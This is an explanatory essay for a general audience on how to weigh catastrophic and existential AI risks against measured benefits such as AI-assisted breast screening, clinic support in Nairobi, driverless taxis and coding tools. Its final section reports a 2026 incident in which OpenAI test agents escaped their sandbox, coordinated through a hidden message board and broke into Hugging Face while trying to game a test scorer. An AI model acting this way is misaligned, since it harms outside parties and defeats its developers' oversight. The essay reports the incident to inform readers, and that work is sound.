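# Catastrophic and Existential Risks from AI, Near-Term Benefits, and How to Weigh Them for a General Audience

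## The range of bad outcomes and what a popular account has to weigh

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that normally requires human intelligence, such as translating a letter, writing a computer program or reading a medical scan. The present debate is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build them by training very large programs on text and other data. Some people who work on these models believe that later ones could kill a large part of humanity. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of the ways humanity might end, notes that many leading technologists signed an open letter in 2023 about the risk of extinction from AI.

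For some years mainly specialists argued about catastrophic risks from AI, but by September 2026 the argument had reached the general press. A researcher at Anthropic had put the chance that AI kills everyone by 2030 at more than 10%, and The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) discussed whether it still makes sense to pay into a pension. A popular account, meaning a news report, book, film, broadcast or video for non-specialists, has to cover both such forecasts and AI's ordinary usefulness, often in a few hundred words.

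### From one victim to everyone

The mildest outcomes harm one person, as when a fraudster clones a woman's voice and talks her father out of his savings. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that fraud with faked voices and pictures, privacy violations and discriminatory decisions already harm people daily. Large accidents and attacks are much worse. For example, an AI system that manages a regional power grid could make an error that cuts off heating for a week in January and kills dozens of people. The usual example of mass death is a group that gets an AI model's help in making a new virus and releases it, killing millions.

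Disempowerment, in which humans survive but no longer decide what happens to them, is harder to picture. AI systems might run the economy, the police and the armies, while people live on whatever these systems give them and cannot change this by vote, strike or revolt. Extinction could happen if, for instance, AI systems indifferent to human survival altered the Earth's environment until people could not live in it.

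How bad these outcomes are depends on whether humanity could recover, as well as on how many people die. Permanent disempowerment might kill nobody, yet writers on the subject often class it with extinction because nobody could reverse either. The two main terms in the debate reflect this distinction. A *catastrophic* outcome causes mass deaths or very large damage, but humanity could recover from it. An *existential* outcome is human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future.

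People often use these terms more loosely than that. Some authors treat "existential risk" and "extinction risk" as synonyms, while others include a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors never recover. P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential outcome, often given without a date or a definition. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) calls "doom" a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe. It lists estimates from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of the field, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, side by side. Hinton's estimate is for human extinction, while Amodei's is for things going "really, really badly", which could fall far short of extinction.

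### What counts as a catastrophe

California has put a number on the word. Its Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, obliges large developers to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, the term means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion of property damage or loss. The harm has to come from a single incident, and in that incident the model has to do at least one of these things:

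- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The threshold of 50 people is a legislative choice. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of the state's law set it at more than 100 people, and legislators later halved it. New York also lowered its threshold. When Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) compared the two states, New York's RAISE Act, a similar law for frontier developers, used the term "critical harm" and a threshold of 100 or more deaths. The final version uses California's figures, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier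 AI Models*.

Forecasters set a much higher threshold for catastrophe. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs surveys and tournaments on long-range risks, surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (generalist forecasters with a record of accuracy on short-range questions). The survey defined a global catastrophe as one that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. At today's population that is more than 800 million people, or about sixteen million times California's threshold. The Second World War killed around 3% of humanity, by the usual estimates.

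Other definitions lie in between. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, and each expert saw the others' answers and reasons before revising. They define "catastrophic" as starting at a million deaths or $100 billion. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses "severe harm" instead in its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The forecasters also had a lower category, the "major harm event".

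| Source | Term | People | Money | Dollars per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in AGORA's copy | catastrophic risk | more than 50 dead or seriously injured | more than $1 billion | $20 million |
| Forecasting Research Institute | major harm event | at least 50 dead | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| OpenAI | severe harm | thousands dead or gravely injured | hundreds of billions | roughly $100 million |
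| Saeri and colleagues | catastrophic | more than 1 million dead | more than $100 billion | $100,000 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | global catastrophe | more than 10% of people alive | no figure | none |

The last column is simple division, but it matters because every threshold in the table except the last, which counts only deaths, can be met in either of two ways, and the two are seldom equally hard to reach. In the experts' study, the financial threshold is very low relative to the death threshold. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. Five years at that rate would pass $100 billion without a single death. Most of that crime may have nothing to do with AI, and the figure only illustrates the size of the sum. So a reader who hears that experts fear a "catastrophic" outcome may picture a million deaths, when financial losses alone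 could meet the definition.

The top level of that scale also covers a very wide range of harms. In the version that MIT FutureTech published, which lists ten kinds of harm in parallel columns, the fifth and highest level includes "more than a million deaths", "existential threat to humanity", economic collapse, a total surveillance state and a permanent authoritarian order. Inequality and unemployment was one of the risks that the experts thought more than 10% likely to reach this level even with sensible precautions, and most of them probably did not have a million deaths in mind. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on one kind of harm, and that a permanent authoritarian order may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The University of Queensland (2026) kept the alternatives when it announced the results, listing deaths, financial losses,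 or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. A journalist who mentions only deaths would misreport what the experts forecast.

A definition can also leave out the disasters that forecasters consider most likely. They most often expected a major harm event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. An unintentional error in power grid software would probably not meet any of California's three conditions, however many people it killed. The statute also exempts lawful activity of the federal government, which presumably includes much of what the armed forces do.

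### The main routes

The simplest route to a bad outcome is misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm. In biology, the worry is that a model could supply knowledge that a would-be attacker lacks. The 46 specialists in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* expected the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths to rise substantially if language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, achieved certain test results. In cyberattacks, people use AI to find and exploit weaknesses in the computers that run hospitals, banks or water supplies.

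Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can stop or correct them. A system pursuing its own goal might treat human oversight as an obstacle. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgement that present systems are not capable of causing a loss of control. They would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios also reports recent cases of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, acting autonomously and maliciously.

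The danger in an AI-assisted seizure of power is that the systems obey the people seizing it. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who might refuse an order, but a small group with sufficiently capable AI might need far fewer of them. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues consulted ranked the centralisation of power among the five most severe risks, and some of the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents argued that rapid progress strengthens the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression.

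In gradual disempowerment, companies and governments hand over work, and later decisions, to AI systems because each handover is cheaper or faster, until these institutions no longer depend on what people do or want. This involves no coup and no one intending harm. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), a researcher who helped develop the idea contrasts it with a sudden "rogue AI" event and thinks that either could end in extinction.

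Finally, AI could lead a war to escalate even if it has no ill will, by making weapons more powerful or by speeding up a military crisis so much that commanders have no time to check whether an alarm is false.

These routes overlap and can lead to one another. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI model helping someone make a bioweapon belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. A cyberattack could start a war, and a war could lead to a dictatorship.

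### Catastrophe short of extinction

People dispute whether any of these routes could kill every human being, and much of the worry among those who take the subject seriously is about outcomes well short of that. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports the results of a 2022 tournament in which experts and superforecasters estimated the chances of a catastrophe, defined as the death of a tenth of humanity, and of extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The median expert thought a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 more than three times as likely as extinction, and the median superforecaster thought it nine times as likely. By the superforecasters' figures for AI alone, which The Irish Times reprinted, a catastrophe is between five and six times as likely as extinction.

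The reason is partly physical. People live in many places, some of them very remote, so an event that killed billions could still leave millions alive. A researcher at RAND, an American policy institute, wrote in Scientific American that even a full nuclear exchange would most likely not cause extinction, though he did not think it absurd that AI might one day kill everyone. An account that covers only extinction therefore leaves out most of what these forecasters were worried about.

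### Benefits delivered and benefits promised

The benefits of AI also need sorting, into delivered and promised ones. Suppose a hospital has half its radiologists read scans with an AI system and half without, and the half with the system find more cancers. The extra cancers found are a delivered benefit, a gain already measured in a trial or in actual use. If the hospital's director then predicts that AI will cure most cancers within ten years, those cures are a promised benefit, one that has been forecast but not yet measured.

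Public argument tends to blur the benefits AI has already brought with those it is predicted to bring. California's legislators opened SB 53 with AI's "potential" for advances in medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science, careful wording that leaves room for doubt. The essay in Scientific American goes further, arguing that people should not give up the benefits AI is likely to bring in order to avoid "a potential but highly uncertain catastrophe". That may be right, but the benefits and the catastrophe are both forecasts, and a reader could fairly ask why the essay treats the benefits as likely and only the catastrophe as highly uncertain. The Forecasting Research Institute announced that its next survey would cover AI's benefits, as a counterpoint to the dangers. Such forecasts are worth having, but they are no more solid than the same panel's forecasts of disaster.

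### A probability and the confidence behind it

Two people can give the same probability with very different grounds for confidence in it. A surgeon who says that 10% of patients die in a certain operation may be drawing on thousands of past operations, so one more death would hardly change the figure. A researcher who gives a 10% chance of extinction from AI has no past extinctions to count. That estimate may summarize a long chain of reasoning, or it may mean little more than "I can't rule it out", and a single new argument or experiment could move it to 2% or 40%.

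Such numbers can be unreliable. In a survey of the public that accompanied the 2022 tournament, estimates of the chance of extinction were about a millionth as large when researchers asked for odds ("one in so many") instead of a percentage, according to the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. An employee of the institute, speaking for himself, replied there that experts and superforecasters were probably less prone to the effect, but that the forecasting of low probabilities is "very little studied". Saeri and colleagues likewise describe their own results as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated real-world frequencies.

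Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, goes further. In a passage from her book *Prophecy* quoted by The Irish Times, she writes that predictions about AI are "all over the place because we are clueless", and so are weak evidence about the world. She points to the gap between a group of nine forecasters, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity at 30.5%, and the superforecasters, who put the chance of extinction at a fraction of a percent. Some of that gap exists because the groups answered different questions. The nine estimated the chance of most people dying by 2200, while the superforecasters estimated the chance of everyone dying by 2100. The remaining gap is still large enough to support her point that the forecasts are imprecise. But it is not evidence that the danger is small, since people who know very little about a risk can underestimate it as well as overestimate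 it. Véliz also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, which assumes we know something about the risk.

Anyone who writes about AI for the public has to weigh benefits that can be measured against a risk of extinction that is much harder to measure. The hospital in the example above can report how many extra cancers it finds per thousand scans, with a margin of error, and can check that figure by scanning another thousand patients. No such trial is possible for extinction, and the fact that it has not happened yet proves little about systems that nobody has built. The evidence consists of arguments, forecasts, laboratory tests and near misses, which are events that did limited harm but could have done far more under slightly different conditions. A writer can still put a percentage for extinction beside a percentage for cancers found, and the two will look alike on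 the page, but nobody knows of a comparable way to check the extinction figure in time for the answer to be useful.

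## Benefits measured in trials and in everyday use

Researchers in Sweden have run a trial much like the imagined one with the radiologists, on almost 106,000 women. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds that the evidence that AI helps doctors spot disease is strongest for breast screening and colonoscopy. Breast screening also shows how many steps there are between reading a scan more accurately and improving a patient's health.

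### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and two radiologists normally read each one. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software gave every mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read each low-risk or medium-risk scan, and two read each high-risk scan.

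The radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper. They found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading work, and false alarms did not rise significantly. An early count of the first 80,033 women had shown a smaller difference, 6.1 against 5.1 per 1,000, which could have been due to chance.

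Finding more cancers does not by itself help anyone. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble, and a woman gains nothing from having one removed. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening, or within two years. These cancers tend to be more aggressive, and a screening programme should keep their number as low as possible.

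Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the comparison group. That is 12% fewer, but the margin of error runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers wanted to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they narrowly did. This is good evidence that the software can safely take over part of the second radiologist's work, but weak evidence that it prevents missed cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced the results as "Fewer missed cancer cases". The count was lower, 82 against 93, but a difference of 11 women among 106,000 could easily be luck.

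The radiologists found about 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. So most of the extra cancers would probably not have surfaced in the next two years. The next screening might have caught many of them, in which case the women gained an earlier diagnosis. Others might never have done any harm. The European panel takes the more hopeful view, because most of the extra tumours were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Gommers and colleagues also found that sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. But that figure rises with every additional cancer found, harmless or not, so it cannot show whether finding the extra cancers helped the women. Comparing deaths from breast cancer would give better evidence, but it would take many more years.

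The saving in radiologists' time is much more certain, and it may be the more valuable result for now because breast radiologists are scarce. Many Swedish regions have started using the method.

### An assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer rather than a doctor. Clinical officers have three years of training and a year's internship. Penda built a tool called AI Consult that sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, during the visit. A green mark means the model flagged no concerns, and a yellow mark means there is advice to read. A red warning opens automatically, and the officer has to acknowledge it but may ignore the advice.

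*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult, an AI tool that supports clinical decisions. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool reviewed notes from 5,666 of these visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group that had it. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the reviewing physicians and took part in the analysis. When two physicians reviewed the same notes, they agreed on whether there was an error only somewhat more often than by chance.

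The tool did little at first. In the first month, its users made about 4% fewer treatment errors than their colleagues, possibly by chance, and they left red warnings unresolved about as often as colleagues who could not see them. Penda's managers then coached the clinicians, appointed enthusiasts in each clinic and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. Engineers also made the software faster. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to 20%, half the rate in the other group, only after these changes. So part of the improvement came from persuading clinicians to read the warnings.

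Penda telephoned patients eight days later to ask whether they felt better. In the AI group, 3.8% did not, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could also be due to chance, and about 60% of the patients never answered.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, stricter trial, which ran from April to July 2025. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed 9,691 patients for two weeks. There were 102 treatment failures, such as a death or symptoms that did not clear up, among 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 among 4,654 in the group without AI (2.0%).

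In the raw count, patients in the AI group did slightly worse. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a margin of error from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjustment can reverse a result when the groups are spread unevenly, as they were here. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the other. The adjusted figure is the one to use, but it does not show that patients benefited. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a report from the American broadcaster NPR, gave the 23% figure and correctly noted that it was not statistically significant, but did not mention that the raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI.

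The notes were clearly better. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that the recorded diagnosis was appropriate were about 1.7 times as high with the tool, as were the odds for the treatment plan. Little of this improvement reached the patients. One reason may be that officers often disregarded good advice. The panel judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 red warnings to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate (and 4% unsafe to some degree), yet the officers fully followed only about 20% of them.

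Another reason is that most people who visit a clinic with a fever recover regardless of what the clinician writes down. A co-author of the trial told NPR that with failures this rare, it would take about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Agweyu and colleagues' best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the data are consistent with anything from 13 fewer to one more. If that estimate is right, the benefit would be large for a tool that costs 4 cents per patient. The clinics in the trial already had unusually good quality control, so a worse-run clinic might benefit more.

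The NPR report opens with a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow warning prompted the clinical officer to check his heart, and she heard a murmur that she says she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. The statistics don't cast doubt on this story, but they can't show how often such cases occur.

### Driverless cars

The outcome that people care about is easier to measure in road traffic, because crashes that injure someone usually leave a record. By June 2026, Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs driverless taxis, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes that seriously injure or kill someone.

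Nobody randomly assigned passengers to a self-driving car or a human driver, so the results are reliable only if the comparison with human drivers is fair. Waymo bases its human crash rate on police records of crashes involving passenger vehicles in the same cities, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because the American road safety agency estimates that 32% of them go unreported to the police, whereas Waymo has to report all of its own.

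If the estimate of unreported crashes is too high, that last step makes Waymo look safer relative to human drivers than it is. But even if the police had heard of every injury crash and no correction were needed, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower.

The results have also been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts that a 2024 comparison by Kusano and colleagues, when Waymo had driven only 7.1 million miles, already found 80% fewer injury crashes. A later one at 56.7 million miles found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. These papers were peer-reviewed, but Waymo counts them among its own safety publications, and the figures for 271 million miles are the company's own update. A study of insurance claims, which does not depend on police reports, also found substantial reductions. *Where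 ADS Crashes Differ* looks at the mix of crash types among all American operators of driverless cars and finds a pattern that fits Kusano's results, though this method cannot show how often the cars crash.

Waymo's cars do better in some situations than in others. At intersections, Waymo counts 15 injury crashes where it would expect 404 from human drivers. For rear-end crashes, it counts 88 where it would expect 169. Rear-end crashes make up about half of the injury crashes the cars still have. The figures ignore who was at fault, so they do not show how many of these a better automated driver could have avoided.

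These results apply only to the roads where Waymo drives, so they don't show how safe the cars would be on a country road in a snowstorm. Quartz (2026) reported the analysts' caution that the cars stay on urban roads the company has mapped beforehand. It also said the comparison was with human drivers on identical routes in the same period, which makes the match sound much closer than adjusted police figures can be.

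Deaths are still too rare for a good comparison between Waymo and human drivers. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would cause only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered, and one bad accident could completely change the ratio.

### Programming, from written code to finished software

Early trials of AI tools for software developers had mixed results. On short, isolated tasks, the tools made developers 21% to 56% faster. But in a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI. That result is now mostly of historical interest, because many of today's tools are agents that write an entire change to a program by themselves, and developers have had far longer to get used to AI tools.

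*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their productivity within a year. The measure was the number of pull requests, which are packages of changes that a developer submits for inspection before they join the shared code. The average active developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

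But not all of that increase came from AI. Other things changed at the company, and the developers who used AI most had already been the most productive before they started using it. He and his colleagues therefore compared each developer with their own earlier output, and then with developers whose use of AI had not changed in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two more cautious methods put the average gain from adopting AI at only 14% and 18%, and neither figure is clearly different from zero. The researchers think these methods underestimate the effect, because the gain grows as people use the tools for longer. That is plausible, but the size of the effect remains quite uncertain.

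The typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the developers were not raising their measured output by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. Longer hours account for at most a fifth of the gain.

Problems arose at the next step, when a colleague is supposed to check the code. The load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated AI reviewers filled the gap, so by the end AI was checking a lot of AI-written code. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, which is somewhat reassuring. But defects that take a year to show would not appear in these figures, and the researchers did not measure the value of the added code.

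This company was also an especially favourable place for AI. It didn't limit use of the tools, and monthly spending on Anthropic's Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. Even there, the gain in code repositories that predated 2022 was only about 12% and could have been due to chance. He and his colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry rather than an average.

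Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180%, while releases, the versions of a program that go out to users, rose by only 30%. The gap can arise because writing code is only part of the work. Suppose it takes 40% of the time needed to bring out a new feature, and the rest goes to deciding what to build, testing it and getting it approved. A tool that doubles the speed of writing code then saves 20% of the total time, and even one that writes it instantly saves only 40% unless the other steps also speed up. A news report that quotes the 180% and one that quotes the 30% could both be accurate, yet give readers very different ideas of what AI does for the economy.

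### Specialised systems and frontier models

The arguments about human extinction mainly concern frontier models and their successors, and two of the benefits described here have little to do with such models. The Swedish trial used software called Transpara, which *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes as based on a convolutional neural network, a kind of program that learns to recognise patterns in images. Transpara only reads mammograms, so it could not help anyone make a virus, and it cannot form plans of its own. Waymo's system is far more complicated, but it also does only one job, which is driving.

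AI Consult and the programmers' tools, by contrast, run on general-purpose models. AI Consult uses GPT-4o, which was among the most capable of these when OpenAI released it in 2024. The software company's developers had access to several frontier models, one after another.

| Benefit | Kind of system | What clearly improved | What remains uncertain or unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | specialised | cancers found, radiologists' time | interval cancers, deaths |
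| Driverless taxis | specialised | injuries on city streets | deaths, other kinds of road |
| Clinics in Nairobi | general-purpose | quality of notes and treatment plans | patients' recovery |
| Programming | frontier | number of code changes | size of AI's share, value of the software |

In these examples, the strongest evidence that AI protects people from physical harm comes from a specialised system, Waymo's. The sample is small and uneven, and general-purpose models may well have done more good in ways that are hard to count, such as explaining a tax letter to someone who would otherwise have paid for advice. Still, an article that weighs "AI finds cancer" against "AI could kill everyone" is mostly comparing two different technologies, so a person could consistently want AI in every screening clinic and want companies to stop building stronger frontier models.

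One objection is that stopping now would mean giving up the larger benefits that better general-purpose models would bring. Penda's tool does let its clinics swap in a stronger model at any time. But Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because advice is no use once the patient has gone to the pharmacy. Korom and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI, wrote that the most critical bottleneck in medical AI had shifted from the quality of the models to putting them to work in real clinics. If that is right, a good part of the benefit in medicine could come from models that already exist.

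### From a promise to a measurement

The largest benefits claimed for AI have not happened yet. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has forecast decades of medical progress within a few years. If he is right, the lives saved would far exceed every benefit in the table above. No trial has tested this forecast, and it is too general for any trial to test.

A promise can be tested if it has a definite outcome, a deadline and something to compare the result with. "AI will transform our engineering" is too vague to test. The software company's target named the measure, the amount and the date, and the company's records went back to before most of its developers used AI. Outsiders could therefore later establish that the developers had reached the target, and that AI was probably only partly responsible.

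In medicine, one might count the new treatments that pass their final trials each year, compare that number with earlier decades, and then check whether deaths from the diseases they treat have fallen. The number of promising molecules an AI system proposes would be a poor substitute. Like the number of pull requests, it measures activity, and most candidate drugs fail before they reach patients.

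Measuring benefits takes time, and AI cannot shorten some parts of it, such as two years of follow-up. The first women joined the Swedish trial in April 2021 and the final results appeared in January 2026, even though the software only had to read pictures. This is a reason to doubt that decades of progress could fit into a few years, though perhaps a weaker one than it seems. The Kenyan researchers would need so many patients because they were looking for a small change in a rare event. If a drug saved half the people with a disease that is now always fatal, a much smaller trial would show it fairly soon.

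Some predicted benefits of AI are better supported than others. Korom and colleagues calculated that AI Consult would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year if every clinician at Penda used it. This forecast extends a measured effect to more visits in the same clinics. Predicting the tool's effect in a rural public hospital would require more extrapolation, and predicting that AI will cure diseases nobody can treat today would require far more.

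Jonathan Chen, a Stanford physician who was not involved in the Kenyan trial, told Michigan Public that he was most excited about the possibility that AI could help more people see a clinician at all, which the trial had not examined. Researchers could test that fairly cheaply by introducing the tool in some districts before others and counting how many sick people get an appointment within a day.

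## Harms on record and tests of dangerous capabilities

Harms from AI mostly come to light one at a time, when a victim goes to court, a journalist asks questions or a company searches its own records. Nobody runs trials to count how many people AI harms. Most known cases involved harm to one person or one family, but some events of 2026 were near misses. Researchers also run controlled tests of whether AI can do what a much larger disaster would require.

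### What incident databases count

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers news reports about AI. It sorts the reported events into incidents, in which AI contributed to harm, and hazards, in which AI plausibly could have. An AI system writes the summaries, and the OECD asks readers not to treat them as its official views.

The total depends heavily on what counts as one event. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is a single entry about break-ins at three organisations by models that Anthropic was testing. Anthropic counts three incidents across six test runs. In one of the incidents, a harmful program ran on 15 computers. A database could reasonably list these break-ins as one event, three, or more than a dozen.

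Databases of this kind miss harms that nobody notices or reports. For example, a job applicant whom a program wrongly rejects may never learn that a program was involved. The databases also rarely record how often people used AI without trouble, so readers usually can't turn the totals into a rate, as Waymo can by dividing its crashes by its miles. If the number of entries doubles in a year, AI may have become more dangerous, more people may have used it, or more journalists may have written about it. The databases are useful for finding examples of harm but much less useful for judging trends.

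### Deaths, fraud and sexual images

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had killed himself that April. They allege that ChatGPT became his confidant over several months and encouraged him instead of steering him towards help. OpenAI denied responsibility in its reply that November, and the chatbot's role remains in dispute.

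Many similar suits have followed. The family of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusion that she was spying on him. In April 2026 a federal judge let the family's suit continue alongside a separate one on behalf of his mother's estate. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the dispute was over whether both suits could run at once, so the judge did not decide whether ChatGPT had caused any harm. A California court has combined the estate's case with a dozen others.

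A Canadian mother sued OpenAI in June over her daughter's suicide (Law360, *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*). In Florida, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the man who carried out the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In one week of October 2026, eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs brought new complaints of various kinds against the company (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

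The number of lawsuits is a poor guide to the number of deaths that chatbots cause. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, then more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them would kill themselves whatever a chatbot wrote, and lawyers who examine a person's messages in detail still cannot find out what that person would have done without the chatbot. In a group this large, a flaw too slight to notice in any one conversation could also cause many deaths without any family suspecting it.

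Individual cases of fraud using AI are easier to trace than the total losses. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which the colleagues on screen were fakes. Nobody knows how much of the money lost to online crime each year goes to fraudsters who used AI, partly because victims often can't tell whether a voice on the phone was real. People can also use AI to make sexual deepfakes, which are fake nude or sexual pictures of real people, from just an ordinary photograph. In January 2026, the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X after users had its chatbot, Grok, make sexualised pictures of women and children.

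These are the harms people are most likely to experience, and they are reason enough to regulate chatbots and image generators. They are weak evidence about catastrophes, though, because even a thousandfold increase in bank fraud using cloned voices would not cause a disease epidemic.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The 2026 incidents with AI agents bear more directly on catastrophic risk, because nobody had told the systems to attack the victims. Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network, and that it did not yet know which model was responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models and data. Five days later OpenAI said the agents responsible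 were its own.

OpenAI was testing how well several models, some of them unreleased, could exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sealed environment. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents found a way to leave each other messages, got access to the internet and attacked outside companies in search of a way to pass the test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that used this improvised message board and about 700 that joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

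The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board were among those 198. Many agents already had the answer, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring software to check how they had got it. So they kept looking for ways to fool the scorer, and thought Hugging Face might hold clues. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

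Many agents also wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or wrong. Wijk and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the 533 agents on the message board during the main attack quickly joined it anyway. One agent stopped before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part, and some took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data.

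OpenAI's staff could have stopped this earlier. In late May, a team there saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant that behavior was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported several such missed signals. OpenAI had also left off many of the protections it applies to its public products because it wanted to measure everything the models could do.

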